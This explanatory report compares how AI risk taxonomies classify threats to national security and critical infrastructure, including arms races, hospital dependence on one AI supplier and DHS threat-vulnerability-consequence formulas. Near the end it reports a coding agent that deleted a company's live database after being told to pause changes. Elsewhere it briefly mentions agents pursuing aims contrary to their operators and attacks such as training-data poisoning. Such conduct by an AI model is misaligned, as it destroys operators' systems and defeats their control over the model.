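# National security and critical infrastructure as a category of AI risk

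## What the category covers and how a risk is assigned to it

Researchers sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways, including by what the risks threaten. The category "national security and critical infrastructure" covers the risks AI poses to peace between states, to the security of a single country, and to services a society cannot do without, such as power, water, health care, finance and government administration.

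Suppose two rival states each believe that whoever builds a far more capable AI system will gain a lasting military advantage. Both speed up their programmes, hide their progress and assume the worst about the other side. Then two of their warships collide. The race has made both governments more willing to fight, because each fears that waiting will favour its rival. No AI system has malfunctioned or been used in an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes this kind of arms racing, along with miscalculation and machine speed, as a way AI could make humans more likely to choose war, even if no government ever lets a machine make the launch decision.

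Suppose a network of hospitals relies on one outside supplier for a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, as large language models do). Staff use it to sort incoming patients, schedule operations and write up notes. The supplier's service then fails by accident. The hospitals have no replacement ready and too few people who remember the paper procedure, so operations stop and ambulances go elsewhere.

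These cases share a category because in both the harm falls on a state or on something a state must keep running. The arms race is an instance of geopolitical destabilisation, a change that makes conflict, coercion or a breakdown of relations between states more likely. The hospital failure shows the exposure of a critical system, meaning the degree to which AI can harm it through attack or failure. Critical infrastructure consists of the assets and services whose loss would seriously harm a society, and each law has its own list of them. "Critical system" is a wider term that also covers public services and decision systems, including military ones, whose failure would do comparable damage. The two kinds of risk can also overlap, because a government whose hospitals fail during a crisis may not know whether the cause is an accident or an attack, and may respond as though it were an attack.

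There is still a fair case for separating them, because they need different remedies. A second supplier and a rehearsed manual procedure would have spared the hospitals most of their trouble, but neither would help the two navies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats geopolitical risk as second-order, meaning that it arises from how states react to AI and not directly from what an AI system does. He concludes that the useful measures are mainly about managing relations between countries, and much less about how AI is developed or deployed. A reader who wants a category to point towards a remedy will therefore probably split this one, though a government that wants to know which dangers it is responsible for has reason to keep it whole.

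### Risk, hazard, threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deals with terrorist attacks, industrial accidents and hurricanes, so its glossary of risk terms suits a category that contains both attacks and breakdowns. The glossary defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on an event's likelihood and consequences (DHS, 2010).

A hazard is a natural or man-made source or cause of harm. A threat differs from a hazard in that it has a target. A badly maintained chemical tank is a hazard to everyone near it, while a group that plans to blow up the tank is a threat to the tank. In the hospital case, the supplier's unreliable software is a hazard, and a hostile intelligence service with the intent and capability to crash it would be a threat. DHS calls a party that has the intent but lacks the capability an adversary, not a threat.

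A vulnerability is a feature of design, location or operation that leaves something open to attack or susceptible to a hazard, such as the hospitals' lack of a fallback. Consequence is the effect of the event. Analysts commonly measure it by the human toll, the economic loss, the damage to an organisation's ability to do its job, and the psychological effect on the public. They also have to count indirect effects, such as disrupted supply chains and new laws, which can be larger and last longer than the direct ones.

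The glossary's entries are not fully consistent. Its formal definition of "threat" includes natural occurrences, although a hurricane has no target. The loose definition is useful in practice because analysts need a number for the threat to calculate a risk, whatever the threat's source. For an attack, they estimate how likely an adversary is to attempt it, given intent and capability. For anything else, they estimate how likely the hazard is to occur.

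### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

US security agencies commonly combine three of these terms in a formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, applies the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence to AI. Threat means the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in institutions and machines that let the threat through. Consequence means what results, including how the damage spreads and how others respond to it.

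In an example from the DHS glossary, the threat, meaning the chance that somebody attempts an attack on a facility, is 5 per cent. The guards fail to stop an attack 10 per cent of the time, and the security equipment fails 30 per cent of the time. The vulnerability, meaning the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Multiplying the threat by the vulnerability gives a probability of 0.0015 that an attack occurs and succeeds. If a successful attack would cost 100 million dollars (a sum added here for illustration), the expected loss is 150,000 dollars.

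The formula's main attraction is that halving any one factor halves the result. A defender who cannot change what an attacker wants can still improve the guards or limit the damage. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of vaccination, which sharply cut the risk from polio without eliminating the virus. Hotlines during the Cold War made governments less vulnerable to misreading each other, and treaties such as New START, which capped nuclear arsenals, were meant to limit the consequences.

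AI can raise all three factors at once. The Federation of American Scientists' shorter briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, uses cyberattacks as an example. AI tools make groups that already intend harm more capable by speeding up the work of scouting a network and writing code to exploit its flaws. Their targets are vulnerable because they run on complicated digital systems and because their staff can fall for deception that AI tailors to each person. A limited break-in can then spread through connected systems, disrupt critical infrastructure and, when tensions are high, lead governments to misjudge one another.

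The longer report further divides threat into intent × capability and covers vulnerability in a separate chapter. Armed forces now depend on commercial cloud companies to store data and run models, and these companies in turn depend on electricity, cables and imported components. An attack on a power grid can therefore cut a military system off from its data and models, even if the system itself is not attacked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, vulnerability is often the factor that defenders can influence most directly, because it results from the choices of designers, operators and institutions.

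### Where the formula fits badly

The formula suits risks that involve an enemy. *Danger Zone*, a Combating Terrorism Center review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, finds that this literature largely defines risk by these three factors. The hospital case has no enemy, so intent is zero. If threat equals intent times capability, the threat and the risk are also zero, even though the operating theatres are empty.

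Replacing "threat" with the likelihood of any hazard corrects the calculation, and the same worked example shows how much this can change the result. In addition to the attack, DHS includes a natural disaster with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance of damage from either is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or 20.12 per cent. An analyst who considered only adversaries would report 0.15 per cent. The numbers are made up, but the mistake is easy to make with AI, where people often talk about "threat models". Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear threat actor.

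The repair still does not explain what causes accidents. For that, the Federation of American Scientists uses normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents should be expected in some systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads faster than operators can diagnose it. Several small faults can combine to cause an accident without any negligence or malice. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They point to aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, where constant vigilance and learning from near misses have kept dangerous work safe.

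Those habits probably would not carry over to AI. They developed inside single, tightly controlled organisations, whereas an AI service usually passes through several companies, and even its developers may find it hard to interpret. If Perrow is right about such systems, no operator can eliminate vulnerability, and it is worth spending money to limit the consequences.

The arms race fits the formula poorly for a different reason. Both states have intent and capability, yet a war could follow that neither intends. Chin found it awkward to name the hazard and the triggering event in such a case, and settled on a destabilised geopolitical environment as the hazard and more or less any incident as the trigger.

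Multiplying separate ratings for threat, vulnerability and consequence makes sense only if the three do not depend on one another. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) lists the failure to adjust for correlations between them as one of the method's basic defects. Suppose the control software of power company A has an open flaw in half of all weeks, and attackers who scan for flaws strike in exactly those weeks. At company B the flaw is open in 60 per cent of weeks, and attackers strike in 60 per cent of weeks without knowing when it is open. The product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for B, so B seems to need help more urgently. In fact attackers get into A in half of all weeks and into B in only 36 per cent, so A should rank higher.

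In principle, the DHS measure avoids this problem because it defines vulnerability as the chance that an attack succeeds once someone attempts it, and for company A that chance is 1. But an inspector cannot determine that chance by examining only the software, because it depends on what the attackers know and when they attack.

Attackers also respond to defences. If a government puts barriers around one building, attackers may pick a neighbouring one. Cox therefore prefers two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least damage. He adds that the three inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and that adding up risks scored this way does not give a meaningful total.

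The Federation of American Scientists accepts much of this but calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation. It also raises a complication specific to AI. Poor training or weak oversight could leave an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, pursuing aims that conflict with those of its operators. The vulnerability would then have produced the threat, so the two could not be multiplied as separate factors. This concern matters most to people who expect AI systems to become highly autonomous. Even without it, the formula is more useful as a checklist of places to intervene than as a way to calculate which danger is greatest.

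### Sorting rules

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into kinds by a rule, which may be stated or left for the reader to infer. The four rules that matter most for this category sort risks by the cause of the harm (a human or an AI system), the intention behind it, how it happens, and who or what is harmed.

The same event can have several correct labels, depending on how a taxonomy sorts risks. For example, a criminal gang might use a language model to write code for breaking into a water utility, then use that code to stop the pumps and leave a town without running water for two days. This is a human-caused harm when sorted by cause, and misuse (harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system) when sorted by intention. It is a cyberattack when sorted by mechanism, and it falls under critical infrastructure when sorted by what was harmed.

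If the pumps instead stop because the utility's own AI controller misreads a sensor, the cause is an AI system, no one intends the harm, and the mechanism is a model error. The event counts as a malfunction, which means harm from an AI system that fails or acts in ways its operators did not intend. Only the label for what is harmed stays the same, because the town loses its water either way. Sorting risks by what is harmed keeps such events together, but it also groups a crime with a technical failure that the police can't help with.

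A taxonomy can also combine rules. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, whether the harm comes from a model succeeding at something unwanted or failing at something wanted, and whether the effects reach third parties. He classifies a cyberattack as intentional and first-order, even when it cripples critical infrastructure or inflames an international conflict, and geopolitical risk as unintentional and second-order. The two halves of this category are therefore nearly opposite kinds of risk by his dimensions.

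### Four questions for every case

The label a case gets depends on the sorting rule, so comparing cases requires a fixed set of questions. The four questions below draw on those rules, but they are this report's own and have no standing in law or the literature. The table applies them to the two opening cases.

| Question | Arms race between two states | Hospitals whose AI supplier fails |
|---|---|---|
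| What does the event harm? | Peace between the states, and then their people | Health care, a critical service |
| What part does AI play? | Object of rivalry | Faulty component |
| Who intended the harm? | Both governments want to win the race; neither need want a war | Nobody |
| How far does the harm spread? | To allies, trading partners and bystanders | To patients of these hospitals, and to every other customer of the supplier |

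Whether a case belongs in the category depends on what the event harms. AI can play four roles in a case. It is a weapon when someone attacks with it, a target when someone attacks or manipulates it, a faulty component when a critical system relies on it and it fails, and an object of rivalry when states compete to possess it. AI can play more than one role in the same case. For example, when an intruder feeds false readings to a water utility's AI controller, the controller is first a target and, a moment later, a faulty component.

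The question about intention is whether anyone meant to cause the harm, since a deliberate act can cause harm that nobody wanted. A gang that breaks into a hospital to steal records may not have wanted to stop the operations, and a state that races for an AI system may sincerely hope never to fight. Spread has to be assessed separately because the size of a fault is a poor guide to how far the damage will reach. When a supplier fails, the damage stays local if it serves only one hospital network, but if it also serves the ambulance dispatchers, the pharmacies and the health ministry, all of them stop at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component or supplier. A hospital that has arranged to send patients to its neighbour may find that the neighbour uses the same model.

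## Taxonomies that spread these risks over other categories

Two well-known references on AI risk, the AI Risk Repository and the International AI Safety Report, have no category for national security or critical infrastructure. The Repository is a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain, and the Report is a research survey that several governments support. Both cover many of the dangers described above, but their headings mostly describe who causes the harm or how it happens, so a reader who wants to know what AI could do to a state has to look under several of them.

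### How the MIT team built its repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected other people's published lists of risks and looked for an arrangement that would hold them all. Their searches and consultations produced 17,288 documents. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices which documents were likely to be relevant, and 43 met their criteria. Experts and members of the public have since suggested more documents, and the database has grown from about 770 risks in August 2024 to 1,725, drawn from 74 documents, in the March 2026 version.

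Slattery and colleagues accepted only broad classifications of AI risk into the repository. They excluded documents about a single kind of risk, sector or place, and any not in English. A specialist study of AI in nuclear command, or of attacks on electricity grids, would be excluded whatever its quality. The repository therefore shows how general lists of AI risk treat security, but contains little of what security specialists have written about AI.

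The team sorted the risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy, which they adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. Each criterion also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The source documents attribute 42 per cent of risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and present 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional.

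The domain taxonomy groups risks by subject. It began as a 2022 classification of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. The MIT team tried to fit a sample of risks into it, examined the risks that didn't fit, revised the categories and tried again. The risks that didn't fit were mainly technical failures, attacks on AI systems, and problems of competition and governance. After three rounds, the team had seven domains and 24 subdomains.

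| Domain | Subdomains | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups | 14% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false information; 3.2 loss of a shared reality | 5% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud and manipulation | 16% |
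| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance on AI; 5.2 people losing control of their own decisions | 7% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 power centralisation; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 human work losing its value; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 failures of governance; 6.6 damage to the environment | 19% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks | 26% |

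These numbers come from the paper. The repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps two of them, so that fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons are 4.3.

Slattery and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy as a classification of hazards and harms, but it sorts risks by several different criteria. Domain 4 covers what bad actors do, domain 6 covers what happens to societies, and domain 7 covers what goes wrong inside AI systems. The team acknowledges that starting from an existing framework imposes a particular perspective. That framework was first designed for the harms of language models, so it probably gave them little reason to include wars between states.

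### Where the security risks ended up

Most of the risks a defence ministry would look for first are in 4.2, which covers the use of AI to write malicious code, develop weapons or cause mass harm. Its longer description includes an attacker who uses AI to find the weak points of a national power grid and cause outages. The gang's break-in at the water utility with a language model's help also falls under 4.2. The fault in the utility's AI controller falls in a different domain, under 7.3, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably.

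The taxonomy also places military AI in 4.2. In its second draft, lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight, had their own subdomain alongside other technical failures. The next draft dropped that subdomain. The team does not explain the change in its list of revisions, but its description of 4.2 suggests a reason. Slattery and colleagues accept that such weapons can fail in ways that neither their makers nor their operators intended, and that the danger is then not confined to malicious actors, but they treat the risk in most cases as the result of purposeful human decisions. The domain's name, "malicious actors and misuse", is a poor fit for cases where an army lawfully deploys an autonomous weapon and then loses control of it.

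A race between states falls under 6.4, competitive dynamics. The definition includes "state-like actors" as well as companies, but the harm it names is the release of unsafe and error-prone systems. The longer description adds a military arms race in which governments take reckless risks, such as letting AI conduct cyberattacks or direct swarms of drones, but war is at most implied. In the warship collision described earlier, however, the danger comes from what each government believes about the other, and no unsafe system has been released.

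The MIT team's coding of Chin's paper shows how a security label can disappear. Chin names six catastrophic risks, one of which is geopolitical risk. The team recorded his paper under five subdomains: 4.2, 5.2, 6.4, 6.6 and 7.1. His chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and his cyber risks fit 4.2, his two kinds of loss of control fit 5.2 and 7.1, and his environmental risk fits 6.6. Geopolitical risk therefore probably falls under 6.4, competitive dynamics. That label omits Chin's explanation that the danger lies in how states react to AI.

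Subdomain 4.1 covers propaganda, censorship and mass surveillance, and 6.1 covers the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. Both matter to national security, but in both the state is often the wrongdoer. 4.1 includes governments that spy on their own citizens, and 6.1 includes the rise of a totalitarian regime that people then cannot dismantle. A foreign campaign to sway an election therefore shares a category with a government's campaign against its own opposition. This grouping makes sense for a civil liberties group because the tools are the same, but an intelligence service would want to separate the two.

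Hospitals also appear in 6.1, in a list of essential services that might come to depend on AI. The harm described there is that people who are already disadvantaged may find it harder to get care. An AI supplier's failure that stops operations for every patient is a different kind of harm. The description of overreliance, 5.1, is mainly about individuals who trust a chatbot too much, confide in it or follow its bad advice, so despite its name the category barely covers a hospital network that cannot replace its supplier in time. The supplier's fault itself could go under 7.3. Category 7.6 includes the chance that one failure sets off others, but only among AI systems that interact with one another, and only 7 per cent of the documents mention any risk of that type.

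Attacks on AI systems themselves belong to 2.2. They include corrupting a model's training data, tricking it with carefully written instructions and exploiting flaws in the hardware it runs on. This category would include an intruder feeding false readings to a utility's controller, alongside attacks on ordinary commercial software. Finally, 6.5 covers risks that governments contribute to by failing to regulate, through laws that lag behind the technology, unclear liability, and officials who know less than the companies they oversee.

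### What a search for "national security" misses

None of the 24 short definitions contains the words "national security" or "critical infrastructure". The longer descriptions mention national security under 7.4, lack of transparency, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an opaque system's military decisions. A reader who searched both for "national security" would find a paragraph on explaining AI decisions and miss the power grid, the arms race, the election campaign and the corrupted model.

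Searching by subdomain instead returns too many irrelevant entries. The seven subdomains that bear most directly on states (2.2, 4.1, 4.2, 5.1, 6.1, 6.4 and 6.5) contain about 31 per cent of the coded risks, or more than 400 entries, many of which have nothing to do with a state. Someone would have to read them one by one, and would still miss the failures of critical systems in subdomain 7.3.

Slattery and colleagues left some risks uncoded because the source described them too broadly, such as "damage to political and economic institutions." They had good reason, since the phrase identifies neither a cause nor an event. But it does identify what is harmed, so a taxonomy organized on that basis could have used it.

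The frequencies also do not show which risks are most serious. Competitive dynamics accounts for only 1 per cent of the coded risks and appears in 21 per cent of the documents. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports how severe 272 experts thought each risk could become over five years. Competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. These ratings are opinions and do not prove that races between states are so dangerous, but they show that it would be misleading to read the 1 per cent as a sign that the risk is small.

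### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The International AI Safety Report uses a much simpler scheme. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) describes the latest edition as a synthesis of existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its chair has ultimate responsibility for it, and the governments that supported it do not necessarily share its views.

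The 2025 edition, whose first author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks here are broad effects on society that no single model's capabilities explain, though EU law defines the term differently. They include market concentration and single points of failure, so the risk to hospitals that all rely on one supplier clearly belongs in that category.

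The MIT team also coded this edition, so the two schemes can be compared. They found risks in 11 of their 24 subdomains, including influence at scale, cyberattacks and weapons, power centralisation, and lack of robustness. They recorded none under AI system security, overreliance, competitive dynamics or governance failure. The edition may still discuss these subjects, because the coders extracted only what a document presents as a risk, not every subject it mentions. But the gaps suggest that its list of risks does not include an arms race between states.

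The coding also shows that mapping one taxonomy onto another can lose information. Of the 11 subdomains, power centralisation best fits market concentration, and the coders probably put it there. But that subdomain is about who gets the power and the benefits, and its definition does not include common-cause failure.

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", and the systemic risks it lists are those to labour markets and human autonomy. Neither heading fits the hospital failure as well as the older one did. An analyst who compared the two lists might conclude that dependence on a few suppliers had become less dangerous over the year, when only the report's scope had changed. Lists of this kind are a poor basis for tracking a danger over time unless someone checks that the headings still cover the same risks.

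Military AI is hard to place in any three-part scheme of this kind. Suppose an army buys drones that choose their own targets. If it uses them as intended, its own government will not call the use malicious, though the people under attack may. If a drone strikes a bus by mistake, that is clearly a malfunction. If a neighbouring state sees the drones and rushes to build its own, the result is systemic in the everyday sense, but it is neither a labour market problem nor a loss of personal autonomy.

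Critical infrastructure risks divide more neatly into attacks, which fall under malicious use, and faults, which fall under malfunctions. But in the first hours of a blackout, investigators are still trying to determine whether an attack or a fault caused it.

### Why sort by mechanism at all?

Despite these gaps, sorting risks by how they arise is useful because risks with the same mechanism often have the same remedy. A developer who makes it harder to obtain attack code from a model helps protect power stations and small businesses. Better testing against unusual inputs helps both a water utility's controller and a delivery company's route planner. If critical infrastructure had a separate category, the developer would have to look up each remedy in two places.

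Slattery and colleagues write for this sort of user. They suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist before releasing a product, that auditors build their tests around the seven domains, and that regulators address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from the behaviour of AI systems with technical standards. None of these people needs to know the total danger to a country, just as an engineer repairs a sensor fault the same way whether the pumps serve a village or a capital.

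The argument is weaker when the remedy lies outside the AI system. A hotline between two governments, or a paper procedure in a hospital, limits the consequences when a model fails or an attacker gets in, but doesn't change how either happens. Such measures are easy to overlook in a scheme that puts the hospital under robustness and the navies under competition. Only a state or an operator can take them, and neither is the main user of a developer's checklist.

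The larger problem is that nobody adds up the harm to a state. A health ministry might face a criminal attack, a supplier's failure and a disinformation campaign about vaccines in the same month. The repository lists these as three entries in three subdomains. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how the risks interact. The interaction would trouble the ministry most, because the staff dealing with the attack are the same people who would have run the manual procedure when the supplier failed.

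The missing category is only partly to blame for this. Putting the three entries under one heading would not produce a total, and Cox's warning about adding up scored risks would still apply. But with a heading, the ministry would know which entries to consider together.

The MIT team acknowledges that many risks fit more than one of its domains. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both misinformation and malicious use. But when the team coded the database, a single reviewer put each risk in the one category that seemed most relevant, and outside coders have not yet tested whether they would make the same choices. National security and critical infrastructure risks touch at least seven subdomains, so their classification depends heavily on one person's judgement about which aspect of a risk is most relevant.

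### The state as a second label

The same initiative avoids this problem in its other projects by keeping the list of risks and adding a separate label for who or what is exposed. In the expert survey, participants rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each of the 24 risks. National security ranked among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance, and the experts judged it extremely vulnerable to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. One expert pointed out that it is exposed both to attacks that use AI and to AI failures that could have geopolitical consequences.

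The survey's "national security" sector covers only the armed forces. The survey groups electricity and water companies with shops and transport firms, and hospitals with childcare. It lists damage to infrastructure separately, as one of ten areas of harm. The ratings are therefore informative about the armed forces but much less so about essential services.

In April 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository published *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a similar exercise for laws and policies. It sorts more than 1,000 documents by risk and, separately, by industry sector, so a user can look for rules on AI system security in health care without needing a dedicated "health care AI security" category.

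The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* includes a national security framework for events that have already happened. The framework grades each incident's effect on the main target country in five categories and identifies other countries affected. It also rates how novel the threat is, how autonomous the AI system was and how soon the danger could materialise. In the tracker, the number of incidents with a high overall rating rose from 10 in 2023 to 29 in 2024. Humans controlled the AI system in the large majority of incidents in the database.

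That rise is weak evidence of a growing threat. A language model assigns the ratings from reports that people submit voluntarily, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that some sampling bias is inevitable. The rise may partly reflect more people reporting incidents. The method is more useful than the count because the tracker also records each incident's cause and risk domain, so an analyst can pick out the incidents that hurt a country most and separate the attacks from the breakdowns.

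## Taxonomies that give these risks a category of their own

The MIT tracker's list of risks has no category for harm to a state, which the tracker adds as a second label. Other taxonomies give such harm its own category, but the scope of that category varies widely. Several include relations between states and leave out the power grid, while one does almost the reverse.

### Security among thirteen systemic risks

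*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories from the academic literature. Three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and kept 86, from which the team identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of those risks. The paper uses "systemic risk" as the European Union's AI Act does, to mean roughly large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. In finance, the term usually refers to the collapse of a whole financial system because its parts are connected.

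In Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, the Security category covers threats to international and national security, such as cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability. Several related risks have their own categories. Warfare covers AI making nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons more effective or more likely to fail. Power covers the concentration of military, economic or political power among those who control the technology. Control covers AI systems that act against human interests, and Governance covers regulators who cannot keep up.

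A single scenario can fall into several of these categories. If two states race to put AI into their nuclear command systems, the race falls under Security, the weapons under Warfare and the winner's advantage under Power. Still, this taxonomy gives arms races a clear place as a threat to peace. The MIT repository puts them under competitive dynamics, where the harm is the release of unsafe systems. The two differ even though Peter Slattery, the repository's first author, also co-wrote this taxonomy with seven others.

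The example of hospitals losing their AI supplier is harder to place. None of the 13 descriptions mentions health care, electricity or infrastructure. The closest category is Economy, which includes instability in the financial system. The omission is odd because the team took guidance from a passage of the AI Act that lists disruptions of critical sectors, interference with critical infrastructure and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

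The reviewers' search terms probably explain part of the gap. They included phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", which an engineer writing about AI in electricity substations has little reason to use. Uuk and colleagues also describe systemic risks as tending to build up gradually, which fits a decline in public trust better than a blackout.

They list the categories alphabetically and record what scholars have written without judging how plausible it is. They call this a first version, based on a rapid review. The Security category therefore shows that academics write about such threats but does not indicate how likely the threats are.

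Regulators have worked with a much shorter list. Chin counts four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Arms races and geopolitical instability are not among them. One likely reason is that a developer can test whether its model helps people write malicious code, but cannot learn from testing a model how governments will react to each other in a crisis.

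### Where a technical fault becomes a dispute between states

For the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, sorted the risks into two clusters in 2023. The first holds risks of the technology itself:

- **Safety risks** come from built-in limits, such as brittleness, the tendency of a model to fail when conditions differ from its training.
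- **Cybersecurity risks** are deliberate attacks on the way an AI system learns or acts.
- **Human–machine interaction risks** arise when people misuse or misunderstand a system, for example because they trust it too much.

The second cluster holds risks to global security:

- **Miscalculation** covers uses of AI that distort decisions about force or let relations between states deteriorate.
- **Escalation** means that AI makes a conflict grow, whether anybody intends it or not.
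- **Proliferation** means that people misuse AI to spread new weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

She separates failures in a system from their effects on peace, but expects risks to cross from one category to the other. For example, when a system that is not robust malfunctions, the malfunction can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

Puscas was laying the groundwork for confidence-building measures, arrangements such as information exchange and verification that reduce mistrust between governments. Her two clusters show the diplomats who negotiate these measures where a technical fault can turn into a dispute. However, the taxonomy counts harm to a population only when it affects relations between states. The hospital failure in peacetime falls in the first cluster as a safety risk, and there is no category for the harm to patients.

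She acknowledges that other purposes would call for different categories. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had divided the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks. Two British institutes had sorted AI risks by the stage in a system's life at which they occur. An army lawyer might prefer RAND's scheme and an engineer the institutes' scheme, since each could then find the risks they are responsible for.

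Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, draws a wider, political border. He lists 12 risks in four groups of three:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Geopolitical pressures | AI arms race; autonomous weapons; a "technopolar" world in which AI companies rival states |
| Malicious usage | Misinformation and disinformation; defamation; cyberattacks |
| Environmental, social and ethical risks | Environmental damage; economic risks from lost jobs; bias, discrimination and unclear accountability |
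| Privacy and trust violations | Surveillance; censorship; loss of trust |

Arda includes a risk if it could affect political systems, mainly liberal democracies. Almost any risk meets that criterion. He includes environmental damage partly on the basis of research linking rising temperatures to conflict between groups. He acknowledges that the 12 risks overlap and that a broad definition of malicious use could cover much of the geopolitical group, but he keeps the two separate so that he can examine bad actors on their own.

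One advantage of this breadth is that the list includes surveillance and censorship by governments as well as the arms race that governments fear. A security agency writing a taxonomy for itself might well leave out surveillance and censorship.

But Arda has no entry for the breakdown of an essential service, and he treats accidents as part of the arms race. In 2023, Russian jets forced down a remotely operated American surveillance drone in international airspace. Arda argues that an AI system flying the drone might have mistaken the harassment for a serious attack and retaliated on its own. The same kind of misunderstanding could start with a civilian system, but that case has no obvious place in his groups.

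### Critical systems without the armed forces

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with co-leads from Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, has the clearest category for essential services. It sorts the risks of the most capable AI into five areas by main impact: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structures, and catastrophic and existential risks.

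Critical System Risks involve instability in infrastructure, public services and important decision-making caused by errors or operational failures in the AI embedded in them, or by malicious attacks on it. The hospitals fit this definition, as does the water utility's AI controller, whether it misreads a sensor or an intruder feeds it false readings. Because the category covers both accidents and attacks, an operator can consult it before knowing which one stopped the pumps.

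The boundary between categories is harder to apply when attackers use AI. The World Internet Conference puts cyberattacks that use AI under misuse and crime, so a gang that breaks into a water utility with code from a language model belongs there. The Conference acknowledges that one incident often involves several areas, and it classifies incidents by their primary impact. In this case, a police force and a water company could reasonably disagree about which impact is primary.

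Strategic security appears in a third place, under catastrophic and existential risks, together with dangerous capabilities and systems beyond human control. The taxonomy includes an arms race as a possible catastrophe, although it excludes military uses of AI. The report calls these uses an important part of AI safety governance but covers only civilian settings.

The World Internet Conference lists critical systems, misuse and false information as the three areas where AI risks have already caused considerable real harm. Its statistics come from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor recorded about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026.

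Those totals cover every kind of AI incident, from deepfake fraud to disputed automated decisions, and do not show how many involved critical systems. Software gathers and sorts the records from news reports, so more press coverage can by itself raise the count. The conference warns that growth in records does not necessarily mean growth in incidents.

For critical systems, they point to more high-risk deployments and a rising risk of failure, misjudgement and overreliance, which describes exposure more than damage. Their most concrete example of an AI failure that stopped something people needed is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes. The incident shows that an agent can destroy a working system against instructions, but a company database is not critical infrastructure on the scale of a national grid. There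 is a good case for making Critical System Risks a category, but the evidence that such harm is already common is weaker than the conference's summary suggests.

China also has an official scheme, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, it distinguishes endogenous, application and derivative risks and adds a separate framework for managing AI agents. Judging by their names, the three categories cover flaws in the technology, problems in its use and knock-on effects. Like the MIT repository's causal taxonomy, the scheme divides risks by where they come from. Critical infrastructure is not one of the categories, and harm to it could in principle fall under any of them.

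### National security as whatever remains

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that they keep each kind of risk below an acceptable threshold. One of its eight example categories, "major national security threat", covers serious threats to national security or to the continuity of government that the other categories do not adequately capture. The example threshold for this category is 1 in 100,000.

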